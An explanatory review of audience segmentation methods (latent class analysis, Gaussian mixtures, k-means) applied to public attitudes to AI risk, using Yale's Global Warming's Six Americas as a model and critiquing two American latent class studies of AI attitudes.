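# Dividing the public into groups by attitude to AI risk: methods, findings and use in campaigns

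## How a survey sample is divided into groups

Audience segmentation divides a population into groups of people who think alike about a subject. Companies use it to sell products, and political parties use it to win votes. Since about 2020, academics, pollsters and campaign groups have applied it to public attitudes to artificial intelligence, such as whether people expect AI to take their jobs, fill the news with falsehoods, escape human control or improve their lives overall. In a typical study, researchers ask a few thousand people dozens of questions, apply a statistical procedure to some of the answers and report that the public falls into four or five groups, each with a name and a percentage. Much of this work is modelled on *Global Warming's Six Americas*, a 2009 segmentation of Americans by their views on climate change. Organisations that want governments to regulate AI commissioned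 many of the recent studies to learn whom to talk to and what to tell them.

The percentage of people in each group is an estimate from a model. Respondents don't place themselves in a group such as "alarmed", and the percentages change when the analyst changes the questions used in the model or the number of groups. A *segment* here is a group of respondents whose answers follow a similar pattern (individual studies use the terms classes, clusters, profiles or mindsets). An *indicator* is a survey question used to build the segments, rather than only to describe or test them afterwards.

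### Why attitudes and not age or party

The average answer to a survey question can hide how opinion is divided. If the mean answer to a five-point question about worry is 3, everyone may have answered 3, or half the country may have answered 1 and the other half 5. Researchers usually look for such divisions by breaking the results down by age, education or party. This works when those traits go along with opinion, but on AI they hardly do. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 American adults from an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey into four segments by their answers on AI. They then tried to predict each person's segment from age, gender, education, income, race, region, party and ideology. The pseudo-R² was 0.025, where 0 means that these traits predict no better than the segment sizes alone. A campaign that bought advertising by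 age and party would therefore reach the four segments in roughly their national proportions.

Breakdowns by age or party also report each opinion separately, so they don't show which opinions the same people tend to hold. For this reason, More in Common, a research organisation that runs national opinion studies in several countries, sorts people by values. Its analysts have often found a liberal urban group whose members tend to be educated and secular, and who believe strongly in human rights, immigration and environmental causes. Campaigners group people for a narrower purpose, to find those most ready for civic action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used surveys in five countries to identify two segments that looked more ready than the rest.

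A segmentation consists of the size of each segment, or class, and its answer profile. In an invented example, a survey asks three yes/no questions about whether the respondent worries that AI will take jobs, that it will spread falsehoods, and that people will lose control of it. Class A makes up 30% of the sample, and its members say yes to the three questions with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Class B makes up the other 70%, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The full result is these eight numbers. An analyst would probably call class A "the worried", but the name isn't part of the calculation.

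### Latent class analysis, step by step

Latent class analysis, which the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced in 1950, estimates numbers like these when nobody knows in advance who belongs where. The classes are "latent" because the survey contains no question about them. The analyst fixes the number of classes, K, and supposes that every respondent belongs to exactly one. Each class k has a size π_k, and the sizes add up to 1. Each class also has, for every question j, a probability ρ_jk(y) that a member gives the answer y. The probability of a complete set of answers to J questions is then

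$$P(y_1,\dots,y_J)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{J}\rho_{jk}(y_j)$$

To find the probability of a person's full set of answers, the model multiplies together the probabilities of those answers within each class, weights each product by the size of the class, and adds up the results.

Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if answers are independent of one another *within* a class. The method relies heavily on this assumption, called local independence. Once we know that someone is in class A, learning that she worries about jobs must not change our estimate of how likely she is to worry about falsehoods. Across the whole sample, the answers are correlated. In the invented survey, 48% worry about jobs and 52% about falsehoods, so about 25% would have both worries if the two were unrelated. The actual figure is 30%, and under the model the entire excess comes from mixing two kinds of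 people in one sample.

Suppose now that a respondent answers yes, yes, no. Which class is she in? Bayes' rule gives the answer. A member of class A produces this pattern with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072, and a member of class B with probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.096. Weighting by the sizes of the classes gives

$$P(A\mid \text{yes, yes, no})=\frac{0.3\times 0.072}{0.3\times 0.072+0.7\times 0.096}=\frac{0.0216}{0.0888}\approx 0.24$$

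So she has two worries out of three and still belongs, more likely than not, to the less worried class. Her "no" on losing control is rare in class A and normal in class B, and class B is more than twice as large to begin with. (Had the classes been equal in size, the probability would have been 0.43.) The same sum for every possible pattern looks like this:

| Jobs, falsehoods, control | Share of sample | Probability of class A | More probable class |
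| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes, yes, yes | 21.1% | 0.92 | A |
| yes, no, yes | 7.4% | 0.66 | A |
| no, yes, yes | 6.1% | 0.36 | B |
| yes, yes, no | 8.9% | 0.24 | B |
| no, no, yes | 6.4% | 0.08 | B |
| yes, no, no | 10.6% | 0.05 | B |
| no, yes, no | 15.9% | 0.02 | B |
| no, no, no | 23.6% | below 0.01 | B |

Reports for a general audience usually drop these membership probabilities and put each person in the more probable class, which misplaces some people. In the example, the classification error, or share of people put in the wrong class, is 9.9%. The error is 19% for true members of class A and 6% for true members of class B. Rafe and colleagues' segments did about as well, with accuracy between 86% and 95% depending on the segment. These errors generally make segments look more alike than they are in later comparisons. Rafe and colleagues used a correction for this, and careful researchers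 apply one before reporting that one segment supports a law more than another.

The calculation above took the class sizes and answer probabilities as known. Analysts usually estimate them with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation, which starts from random guesses and alternates between two steps. The first step computes everyone's membership probabilities from the current guesses, as above. The second recomputes the guesses from those probabilities, counting people in fractions, so our respondent who answered yes, yes, no counts as 0.24 of a person in class A and 0.76 in class B. The new size of class A is the average of its membership probabilities over the sample, and its new probability of a "yes" on jobs is the share of yeses among its fractional members. The steps repeat until the likelihood (the probability that the model gives to the observed data) stops rising.

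The procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so analysts run it from many starting points. Rafe and colleagues used 500 and got the same best solution when they varied the number. Researchers often don't report whether they took this precaution. In *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025) checked 313 published analyses against methodological guidelines and found that 84% did not mention starting values.

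Three yes/no questions are enough to calculate a two-class model but too few for research, because they leave no spare data to test the model with. They yield eight answer patterns, and therefore seven independent shares, while the model has seven free parameters. Simulation studies recommend more than five indicators, and Rafe and colleagues had nine.

### K-means, latent profiles and Gaussian mixtures

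When every indicator is a numerical score, the corresponding model is latent profile analysis. It describes each class by its average score on every indicator instead of a set of answer probabilities, and it usually assumes that the scores are uncorrelated within a class. Survey answers often fit neither model well, because a scale from "not at all" to "extremely concerned" ranks answers without measuring the distance between them. A common rule of thumb is that analysts can treat such answers as numbers if there are at least five options. *Identifying latent classes with ordered categorical indicators* (2020) tested the rule on simulated data and advises against it, because treating five ordered options as numbers made a wrong number of classes more likely.

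A more flexible method, the Gaussian mixture model, describes the data as a blend of several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre. Some versions allow the clouds to differ in width, and some allow them to stretch diagonally, so that indicators can correlate within a group. Like latent class analysis, the model estimates the probability that each person belongs to each group. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, used a Gaussian mixture model for its five-country survey.

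K-means assigns each person wholly to one group, without probabilities. The analyst picks the number of groups, k, and the algorithm looks for k centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each person to the nearest centre. Even someone almost exactly halfway between two centres is placed entirely in the nearer one's group. The method penalises large distances within a group but, as *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) points out, does not consider whether there are gaps between groups. With k = 4, it will divide even a single round cloud of points into four groups. More in Common lists k-means among its methods, along with hierarchical clustering, which starts with each respondent in a separate group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups.

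### How many segments?

None of these methods fixes the number of segments by itself. The analyst fits the model with one class, two classes, three and so on, and compares. More classes always fit at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. The most common one is the Bayesian Information Criterion:

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\ln L+p\ln n$$

Here L is the likelihood of the fitted model, p the number of parameters and n the number of respondents. A lower score is better. In the Pew data each additional class added 31 parameters (one size and 30 answer probabilities), and ln 5,255 is about 8.57, so a new class improved the score only if it lowered the first term by more than 266 points.

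BIC should in theory fall to a minimum and then rise as classes are added, but in Rafe and colleagues' data it was still falling at seven classes, the most they tried. Two further significance tests also favoured an extra class at every step. They therefore looked for an "elbow", a point after which the gains become small, and put it at four classes. The fourth class had improved BIC by 1,128 points, the fifth by 686, the sixth by 566 and the seventh by 102, so they could equally have put the elbow at six.

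The five-class solution was rejected because its smallest class was too small, at 1.5% of the sample, or about 79 people. Guidelines commonly set a minimum of 5% of the sample, 50 people, or both, because a very small class may reflect a quirk in the data and may not appear again. This class fell short of 5% but would have met the 50-person minimum. Authorities disagree on whether any firm threshold exists, and 54 of the 313 analyses in Sorgente and colleagues' review kept a class below 5%. The rule is a drawback for anyone who studies political mobilisation, since committed activists on any issue may well be 1 or 2% of the public.

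Papers also report entropy, a summary of how sharply the model sorts people:

$$E=1-\frac{-\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\hat p_{ik}\ln \hat p_{ik}}{n\ln K}$$

where p̂_ik is person i's membership probability for class k. It equals 1 when every membership is certain and 0 when the model can do no better than guess. Convention asks for 0.80. The invented survey above scores about 0.64, and Rafe and colleagues' four classes scored 0.819. A high value means that the model can tell its own classes apart, which is different from having the right number of them: in simulations entropy did badly at picking the correct number. Of the studies in Sorgente and colleagues' review that reported entropy, nearly half used it for exactly that purpose. Rafe and colleagues too list it among their grounds for stopping at four.

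Sorgente and colleagues call choosing the number of classes a "critical but subjective decision". Guidelines tell analysts to consider, among other things, whether a solution is interpretable. Of the 313 analyses, 142 mentioned interpretability when choosing a solution, and only ten explained the term. The choice of indicators comes earlier and probably matters more. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) gives the example of social class, which can be defined by ownership, occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact. The choice of variables determines what kind of class the data can show. A survey that asks only about the harms of AI cannot identify people who see both great harm and great benefit.

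The third judgement is what to name the groups, and it is the one readers remember. Rafe and colleagues named their least worried class "AI Ambivalent" because its members' answers were spread widely over the options. This class had the highest trust in AI of the four, and 44% of its members said they were "more excited than concerned". Someone else could have named it "the optimists" from the same data.

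### Types of people, or slices of a scale?

The main objection to all these methods is that they produce groups even when the population has none. Attitudes to AI might vary smoothly, as height does, with no natural break between the worried and the unworried. Answers to different worry questions would then correlate throughout the population. Latent class analysis assumes that answers are uncorrelated within a class, so it can reproduce this pattern only by dividing the range of worry into enough classes that little correlation remains within each.

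Toffalini, Girardi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda* that clustering can split a single population into spurious groups. They simulated 200 people from one population, with eight modestly correlated indicators (0.30), and used BIC to choose the number of groups in a Gaussian mixture model. In all 1,000 runs, this method chose between two and four groups. The groups generally differed only in level, scoring low, middling or high on every indicator. Methodologists call this the "salsa effect", after the mild, medium and hot versions of the same sauce.

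Larger samples do not prevent BIC from selecting too many groups, because they provide more evidence for extra ones. In simulations in *How many data clusters are in the Galaxy data set?*, BIC selected four components in every sample of 1,000 when the groups had the bell shape that the model assumes. When the groups were flat, it selected between five and nine, more than it typically selected with 100 cases. Even when the groups are bell-shaped, a component may not be a group in the ordinary sense. Hennig notes that two bell curves can be so close together that their sum has a single peak.

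In published research, few researchers, if any, seem to check whether their data contain only one group. Toffalini and colleagues reviewed 191 clustering studies of cognitive and behavioural data and found none in which the researchers concluded that there was a single group. Sorgente and colleagues examined 313 analyses, none of which mentioned the salsa effect.

Rafe and colleagues conclude that Americans form "qualitatively distinct" groups in their attitudes to AI and do not line up on one scale from low to high concern. Their own results make that hard to accept as it stands. The most common answer to all six worry questions was "somewhat concerned" in one class, "very concerned" in the next and "extremely concerned" in a third, which is consistent with a single scale. Within classes, 26 of the 36 pairs of indicators were still correlated, a failure of local independence. Rafe and colleagues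 attribute this to questions that share an answer format, but a smooth underlying scale would also leave such correlations. However, the classes did not fall in order of worry on everything. The somewhat concerned, not the extremely concerned, were the most doubtful that AI drives better than people do. There may therefore be a second dimension, perhaps trust, but this would not show that the public divides into four types. Rafe and colleagues did not fit a model with continuous scales to see whether it would do better.

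The usual reply to the objection is that segments can be useful without being natural kinds, meaning divisions that exist before anyone draws them, as chemical elements are often taken to be. Hennig distinguishes "realist" clustering, which aims to discover existing structure, from "constructive" clustering, which aims to split the data for a practical purpose, such as market segmentation. A company may benefit from writing four advertisements for four kinds of customer even if there are no sharp boundaries between them, just as clothes come in small, medium and large. In Hennig's view the two aims overlap, since real groups, where they exist, are usually useful in practice, and a researcher with realist aims must still decide what would count as real.

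It is reasonable to defend segment boundaries as a convenience, but segmentation reports seldom mention the consequences. The size of a segment then depends partly on where the analyst drew the boundaries. The share of Americans who are "extremely alarmed" depends on the cutoff for that group, just as the share who wear a large depends on how clothing sizes are defined. A simple worry score, the sum of each person's answers, might serve a campaign just as well and lose less information. Segments drawn for convenience also provide no evidence that the groups think in different *ways*, which is the usual argument for giving them different messages.

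### Telling the two apart

Researchers can test directly whether classes or continuous scales describe a sample better by fitting both kinds of model to the same answers. A factor model replaces classes with one or more continuous scales, and a person's position on each scale governs their answers. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* (2025) recommends fitting several such models and comparing their fit. *The distribution of parent‐reported autistic and subclinical ADHD traits in children* compared latent profile models, which sort people into classes, with factor models. BIC improved from 5,916 with two classes to 5,673 with six, so someone who fitted only these models might have debated how many classes to choose. But a model with one continuous factor scored 5,634 and a model with two scored 5,591, both better than any of the class models.

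A factor mixture model is a hybrid that divides people into classes and lets them vary along a scale within each class. It can represent, for example, a distinct group of enthusiasts beside a majority whose members differ only in degree. Deciding how many groups there are is still difficult. *Exploring Sensory Subgroups in Typical Development and Autism Spectrum Development* cites the argument that when groups overlap, there may be no proper answer.

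Psychologists also use taxometric tests to detect a boundary between groups. One such test ranks people by one indicator, splits the ranking at every possible point, and plots the difference between the two sides' averages on a second indicator. If there are two real groups, the difference peaks at the split that best separates them, whereas a continuum produces no such peak. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies that applied these tests to developmental conditions. The studies mostly found that attention deficit disorder and language impairment were continua. Findings of a real category, especially for autism, often came from samples that merged separately recruited patients and non-patients, and simulations confirmed that such merging creates false categories from continuous data. A survey on AI that added activists to a public sample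 would run the same risk.

A simpler check is to run the clustering on artificial data that contain no groups and see whether the real data score any better. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* re-examined a well-known claim that depression has distinct biological subtypes. Three clusters gave the best scores on two standard indices, but those scores were not significantly higher than the scores from artificial data drawn from a single bell curve (p = 0.45 and p = 0.19).

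Another check is replication, in which the analyst builds the segments on one half of the sample, fixes every parameter, and tests whether the same model fits the other half. A looser version repeats the whole analysis on the second half and compares the results. Only 12 of the 313 analyses in Sorgente and colleagues' review split their sample in this way, and four more used a second data set. *Using the Multidimensional AIMES to Estimate Connection-to-Nature in an Australian Population*, which segmented Australians by their feelings about nature, found support for two classes in one half of the sample and three in the other.

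A segmentation that changes from sample to sample is neither natural nor of much practical use. Replication doesn't prove that the groups are natural, though, because the same algorithm will tend to divide two large samples from the same smooth distribution in the same places. Rafe and colleagues recovered their four classes when they left out any one of the nine questions, and found similar profiles among Republicans and Democrats, but dividing a single scale of worry into four could have produced both results.

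## Global Warming's Six Americas, the model for AI segmentations

Researchers at the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's Center for Climate Change Communication created the Six Americas to help campaigns decide which Americans to address about global warming, and how. *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2011) describes their method.

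### Building the six groups

"Global Warming's Six Americas" used a survey from September and October 2008 of an online panel that a polling firm had recruited through random telephone calls. The questions took the average person 50 minutes, too long for one sitting, so the researchers split them into two questionnaires about two weeks apart. Of the 3,997 people invited, 2,164 completed both. People who found the subject dull may have been more likely to drop out, and weighting the sample by traits such as age and education would only partly correct for that.

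The survey measured 306 variables, and Maibach and colleagues used 36 of them as indicators: thirteen on beliefs about global warming, nine on involvement in the issue (such as how often people discussed it), nine on behaviour, and five on what government, companies and citizens should do. They ran a latent class analysis from 5,000 random starting points, but tried only five, six and seven classes because they wanted a number that campaigns could use. As in Rafe and colleagues' AI data, BIC was still falling at the largest number of classes tested. Adding a sixth class lowered it by 635 points, and adding a seventh lowered it by another 365. They called the second gain small and chose the six-class solution because it was easier to interpret.

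| Segment | Share in 2008 | Agree that humans are the cause | Worry (out of 4) | Thought given to the issue (out of 4) | Support for nine policies (out of 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarmed | 18% | 88% | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.44 |
| Concerned | 33% | 79% | 3.08 | 2.75 | 3.09 |
| Cautious | 19% | 49% | 2.44 | 2.22 | 2.80 |
| Disengaged | 12% | 39% | 2.31 | 1.71 | 2.68 |
| Doubtful | 11% | 8% | 1.56 | 2.19 | 2.39 |
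| Dismissive | 7% | 1% | 1.12 | 2.82 | 2.00 |

The Alarmed are sure that global warming is happening and is urgent, and many have changed what they buy because of it. The Concerned agree that it is serious but do less about it. The Cautious think it is probably a problem, but not one that affects them personally. The Disengaged have hardly thought about it, often answer "don't know", and are the most likely to say they could easily change their minds. The Doubtful are split on whether it is happening at all, and most of the Dismissive are convinced it isn't.

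Maibach and colleagues say the segments form a continuum, and most columns of the table support this. The exception is how much thought people have given to the issue, which is high at both ends and lowest among the Disengaged. So the segments seem to reflect at least two things, which side people take and how much they care about the subject. Neither Maibach and colleagues nor Rafe and colleagues tested whether continuous scales would fit the answers better than classes.

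### Sixteen years of waves

The share of Alarmed Americans has changed a lot. It was 18% in 2008 and had dropped sharply by late 2009. Maibach and colleagues suspected the drop was due to the recession, the "Climategate" affair over emails stolen from climate scientists, and industry-funded campaigns of denial. Two of their follow-up surveys took place within a month of each other, which let them check whether the method itself was unstable. These surveys put the Alarmed at 13% and 14%, and no segment differed by more than three points.

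Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal report in *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024* that the Alarmed grew more than any other segment, from 15% in 2014 to 26% in 2024, while the Cautious shrank from 23% to 18%. Most of the growth seems to have come by 2020, since Internet Brothers' *New polling on climate change* (2020), a blog post about the Yale data, gives 11% for 2015 and 26% for 2020. The size of the rise also depends on the starting year, since it is eleven points from 2014 but eight from 2008.

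The Alarmed and Concerned together made up 51% of Americans in 2008, 47% in 2014 and 54% in 2024. Their combined share hardly grew over the sixteen years, but the Alarmed came to make up more of it. The shares alone can't show which individuals changed groups. The series continued with *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2025*. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) reports on the underlying survey's interviews with another 1,068 adults in April 2026.

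The researchers did not look for the groups afresh in each later survey. They turned the 2008 result into a fixed formula, called a discriminant function, that weights a person's answers and assigns him or her to one of the six segments, and they applied it to the later surveys. This is the right way to track change, because the boundaries between segments stay fixed while people move across them. But the formula would sort people into the same six segments even if a new latent class analysis would find four groups, or a different six. The later surveys therefore can't prove that America really contains these six groups.

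When researchers start again in other countries, they find worried and unworried groups in most places, but the number of groups in between depends heavily on the study. Using questions from the American study, Morrison, Parton and Hine found six matching segments in Australia, according to *Comparative analysis of Australian climate change and COVID-19 vaccine audience segments*. Other Australian studies, with other questions and samples, found three, four and five. Researchers found five segments in Germany, none of them dismissive, and three in Singapore.

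### Four questions instead of 36

Few organisations can afford to ask 36 questions just to classify people. Maibach and colleagues published a 15-question version along with the original, and it put 84% of their sample in the right segment, though only 60% of the Doubtful. Chryst, Marlon and colleagues (2018), in *Six Americas short survey*, cut it to four:

- How worried are you about global warming?
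- How much do you think it will harm you personally?
- How much do you think it will harm future generations?
- How important is the issue to you personally?

Chryst and colleagues worked from eleven national surveys whose respondents had already been assigned to segments. They used a machine-learning method based on decision trees to rank the 15 questions by how well each predicted a respondent's segment. They then added the questions in that order to a simpler statistical model, one at a time, until it was right about 70% of the time for every segment. Among respondents held back from the analysis, agreement with the full instrument ranged from 70% for the Doubtful to 87% for the Dismissive. The paper also reports an "average accuracy" of 0.91, but that measure overstates the survey's accuracy because it counts every segment a person is correctly kept out of. A fairer summary is that the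 survey places around three in four people in the same segment as the full instrument.

They also gave the short survey to 241 people twice, two to three weeks apart. The correlation between the two results was 0.66. Between 45% and 76% of the people in each segment were placed in the same segment the second time, although some segments had very few people. These inconsistencies matter little when estimating the make-up of a population, provided that the errors roughly cancel out. They are a bigger problem for a campaign that wants to choose individuals to receive a leaflet written for the "Concerned" segment.

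The four questions don't mention causes, scientists, laws or behaviour, yet they recover the segments well, which suggests that most of the 36 indicators were measuring how serious people think the problem is. Much of the rest of the classification depends on "don't know" answers, which identify the Disengaged. People say "don't know" less often in telephone surveys, and in one such survey in Colorado, agreement for that segment fell to 62%.

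Anyone can take the short survey on Yale's website, and researchers can upload their own data and get each respondent's segment back.

### Policy support and behaviour

Maibach and colleagues tested the segments by using them to predict support for nine federal policies, including a treaty to cut emissions by 90% and stricter fuel standards for cars. Segment membership accounted for 41% of the variation in support, compared with 12% for political ideology and 1% for demographic traits. Adding ideology and demographic traits to segment membership did not increase the 41%.

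Hine, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Preaching to different choirs*, point out that this result is partly circular, because the indicators already included how much effort the United States should make and how high a priority global warming should be for the president. Maibach and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that those questions were general, whereas the nine policies were specific. That only partly answers the objection, since someone who wants a large national effort whatever the cost will probably support a treaty too.

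Maibach and colleagues entered the segments in their regression as a single number, with the Alarmed highest at 6. The 41% therefore measures how much a six-step scale of concern explains, and is not evidence that the six groups differ in kind.

Hine and colleagues avoided this circularity in their own survey of 1,031 Australians. They built segments only from psychological measures, such as beliefs, trust and distress, and kept behaviour and policy views aside for testing. The three segments were alarmed (34%), uncommitted (45%) and dismissive (20%). Even without the circularity, the segments explained 28% of the variation in support for climate funding and 18% of the variation in reported behaviour.

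The American data show the same weakness on behaviour even more clearly. The Alarmed were far more likely than others to reward or punish companies for their emissions, but only about a quarter of them had contacted an elected official about global warming in the past year. The Alarmed scored 7.0 out of 10 for turning down the thermostat in winter, and the Dismissive scored 6.2. Maibach and colleagues attribute such small gaps to circumstances their survey didn't measure, such as whether a bus is available, and say the segmentation suits campaigns about global warming better than campaigns to save energy.

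### Do matched messages work better?

The Six Americas segmentation is meant to help campaigners tailor their approach to each group. Maibach and colleagues suggest asking the Alarmed to press for policy and the Concerned to use their power as consumers. For the Cautious and the Disengaged, they propose stories and an emphasis on health. For the Dismissive, they propose promoting energy efficiency without trying to change their minds about the climate. These are sensible guesses based on survey profiles, but experiments are needed to test whether they work.

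Hine and colleagues collected 60 real messages about coping with climate change, on subjects such as floods and bushfires, and showed each participant six at random. They coded every message for six features, including frightening content, specific advice and local impacts, and asked participants how motivated they felt to act or find out more. Frightening content and specific advice raised motivation a little in all three segments (the alarmed, the uncommitted and the dismissive). The researchers compared the dismissive and the uncommitted with the alarmed on each feature and found two differences in twelve comparisons. Mentioning climate change put the dismissive off, and local impacts appealed to them more than to the alarmed.

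Hine and colleagues conclude that campaigns should tailor messages to segments, but their results support only a much narrower rule, which is to talk to sceptics about floods without mentioning the climate. A campaigner might have guessed this rule without a latent profile analysis. The uncommitted and the alarmed, who together made up four fifths of the sample, did not differ significantly on any feature, so one set of messages would have worked for both. Of the two differences the study found, the first is strong, but the second would not be significant after a standard correction for making twelve comparisons.

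An earlier experiment used the American segments. According to Hine and colleagues, Myers and others (2012) randomly assigned people to read news articles that presented climate change as a threat to public health, the environment or national security. With segment held constant, the health article made readers more hopeful. The security article may have angered the Doubtful and Dismissive. This experiment, too, mostly shows which message is best overall, as well as one that could backfire.

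Neither study ran the most direct test, which would give some people the message recommended for their segment and others a message meant for a different one. *Examining Intended and Unintended Effects of Morally Framed Climate Messages* (2024) came closer, but it matched messages to people's moral values instead of their segments. In this preregistered experiment with 715 American adults, matching did not increase support for climate policy or make messages seem more effective. Mismatched messages did seem less effective, so avoiding a bad match may matter more than finding a perfect one.

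### Criticism, and what the AI studies inherited

Hine, Reser and colleagues (2014), in *Audience segmentation and climate change communication*, judged segmentation promising in principle but thought there was too little evidence to justify widespread adoption, especially on whether tailored messages work. Füchslin (2019), in *Science communication scholars use more and more segmentation analyses*, urged researchers to agree on goals and to settle how they choose variables, which methods they use and how much they disclose. ClimateXChange (2023), in the Scottish review *Climate Change Behaviours*, found that evidence was inconsistent and missing across many studies, and questioned the assumption that beliefs lead to attitudes, and attitudes to intentions. It considered simple scales of attitude and concern good enough for campaigns meant only to raise awareness.

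Another criticism is that segmentation is "data mining" without a theory. Chryst and colleagues reply that two established dimensions underlie the Six Americas: whether people accept climate science, and how involved they are in the issue. That answers the criticism, but it is also a reason to use two scales instead of six types. Leiserowitz, Roser-Renouf and colleagues (2021), in *Global Warming's Six Americas*, defend the approach partly by its popularity with governments, media, educators and advocates. This popularity shows that organisations find the segments usable, which was one of the criteria Maibach and colleagues had set, but not that campaigns using them persuade more people.

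Like Six Americas, the AI segmentations sort people by attitude, give the groups memorable names, and often come with advice on what campaigners should say to each. The AI Compass surveys of California and Britain cite Yale as their model. But so far the AI segmentations appear to lack a fixed rule for classifying people in each wave and a short questionnaire that anyone can use, both of which Yale has. Without a fixed rule, researchers have to redraw the groups for a second survey. If the "alarmed" then rise from 20% to 25%, nobody can tell whether opinions or the group's boundaries have changed. Outside researchers also can't easily place new people in the segments without a public questionnaire, and they would need to do that before testing whether the recommended messages work.

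## Two latent class studies of Americans, from 2020 and 2024 data

University researchers, rather than campaign groups, produced two latent class analyses of American attitudes to AI. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022) used a survey of 2,700 adults from February and March 2020, more than two and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rafe and colleagues used Pew's August 2024 survey. The older study is now mostly of historical interest, but its questions covered the benefits of AI as well as the risks, while the newer study's questions hardly covered the benefits.

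### Risks and benefits in 2020

The polling firm YouGov ran the 2020 survey online and matched respondents to the population by gender, age, race and education. The University of Wisconsin–Madison paid for it with money from the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) contains the questions and the overall results. For the ten indicators, respondents rated how likely AI was to have each of five good and five bad effects, on a seven-point scale from "not at all likely" to "certain". Bao put the same ten questions to AI scientists two years later for a doctoral dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

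| AI will... | Public saying "likely" or stronger, 2020 | Public average (1 to 7) | AI scientists' average, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| strengthen the U.S. economy | 25% | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| increase national security | 34% | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| improve individuals' health | 35% | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| reduce bias in human decisions | 23% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| help fight terrorism | 37% | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| worsen inequalities | 40% | 4.3 | 4.5 |
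| give some people too much power | 65% | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| threaten personal liberties | 50% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| change what it means to be human | 39% | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| displace workers | 65% | 5.1 | 5.0 |

None of the ten questions is about catastrophe or loss of human control. The closest is the one on power, but it is about what some people might do with AI. A respondent could call that certain without having thought of an AI system that nobody can switch off.

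Risk researchers often sort people into four types by whether they see high or low risks and high or low benefits. Latent class analysis doesn't presuppose those four, and Bao and colleagues found five classes that fit the scheme only in part. The sizes are as Rafe and colleagues quote them:

| Class | Share | Risks and benefits of AI, as members see them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 33.3% | risks outweigh benefits |
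| Ambivalent | 28.5% | both high |
| Tepid | 24.0% | slightly more benefits than risks |
| Ambiguous | 7.5% | both moderate |
| Indifferent | 6.6% | both low |

There is no enthusiast class, whose members would see high benefits and low risks. The tepid class comes closest, but its members see only slightly more good than harm.

Three of the five classes, making up 43% of the sample, rated risks and benefits about the same. The ambivalent rated both high, the ambiguous rated both near the middle, and the indifferent rated both low. Some of these people surely had a considered view that AI would do a lot of good and a lot of harm. But all ten questions had the same form, so a person who tends to tick high numbers whatever the question would also be put in the ambivalent class, and a person with no opinion who ticked the middle of the scale would be put in the ambiguous one. The scale had no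 "don't know" option, and its midpoint was "somewhat likely". Many respondents probably had no opinion. No more than 13% felt mostly or very well informed about the science, uses, social impact or regulation of AI, and the average score on nine true-or-false questions about AI was roughly four.

The respondents' use of news is some evidence that the ambivalent class reflected real attitudes and not just a tendency to choose high numbers. According to Bao, people who gave roughly equal attention to political and science news were more likely to hold ambivalent attitudes, and people who followed political news much more than science news were more likely to be sceptical. A tendency to choose high numbers wouldn't obviously produce that difference. One would also expect the difference if science reporting focuses on what AI can do and political reporting on what it might do to people, though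 a single survey can't show whether the news shaped the attitudes or the attitudes guided the choice of news.

Demographic traits did little to separate the classes. Bao and colleagues judged that AI was not yet an openly political issue, and thought this gave a chance to involve the public before opinion hardened along party lines. Demographic groups did differ on the simpler question of whether they supported the use of AI. Overall, Calice and colleagues found 45% in favour, 22% against and 33% neither. Among people with a four-year degree, 58% were in favour, compared with 35% of those with no education beyond high school. Much of that gap came from people who answered "neither", who made up 40% of the less educated group and 26% of graduates. Democrats were more favourable than Republicans, by 55% to 40%.

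The classes varied in their support for AI, and Bao and colleagues recommend seeking input from all of them so that a wider range of people has a voice in how AI develops. The public seemed to want that voice, as 65% of the whole sample agreed that the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology. However, the question was not specifically about AI.

### The same questions, put to AI scientists

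For a survey of scientists, Bao emailed 29,655 researchers at American institutions who had published on AI. About 8% responded in March and April 2022, leaving 2,199 for analysis. She dropped two of the ten questions (on bias in human decisions and on what it means to be human) because they didn't clearly measure either risk or benefit in this sample. She again chose five classes, which gave the lowest BIC and made theoretical sense. The classes were ambivalent (41%), supportive (23%), skeptical (21%), leaning towards ambiguity (9%) and leaning towards indifference (6%).

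So a class of enthusiasts does appear when the sample contains enough of them, and its absence from the public in 2020 was probably not caused by the questions asked. Expected benefits explain the difference between the scientists and the public. In the table above, the scientists' averages were more hopeful than the public's on all five benefits, by up to 1.5 points, but within 0.3 points of the public's on all five risks.

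Bao also compared the scientists' classes on questions she hadn't used to build them. On a scale of 1 to 5 for concern that AI would worsen racial discrimination, the skeptical averaged 3.9, the ambivalent 3.3, the ambiguous 3.0, and the supportive and the indifferent both 2.4. The last two classes disagree sharply about the benefits of AI but agree that the risks are fairly low, so their identical scores suggest that this concern depends on perceived risk alone. Support for giving citizens a say in AI regulation followed roughly the same order, at 82% of the skeptical scientists, 71% of the supportive and 61% of the indifferent.

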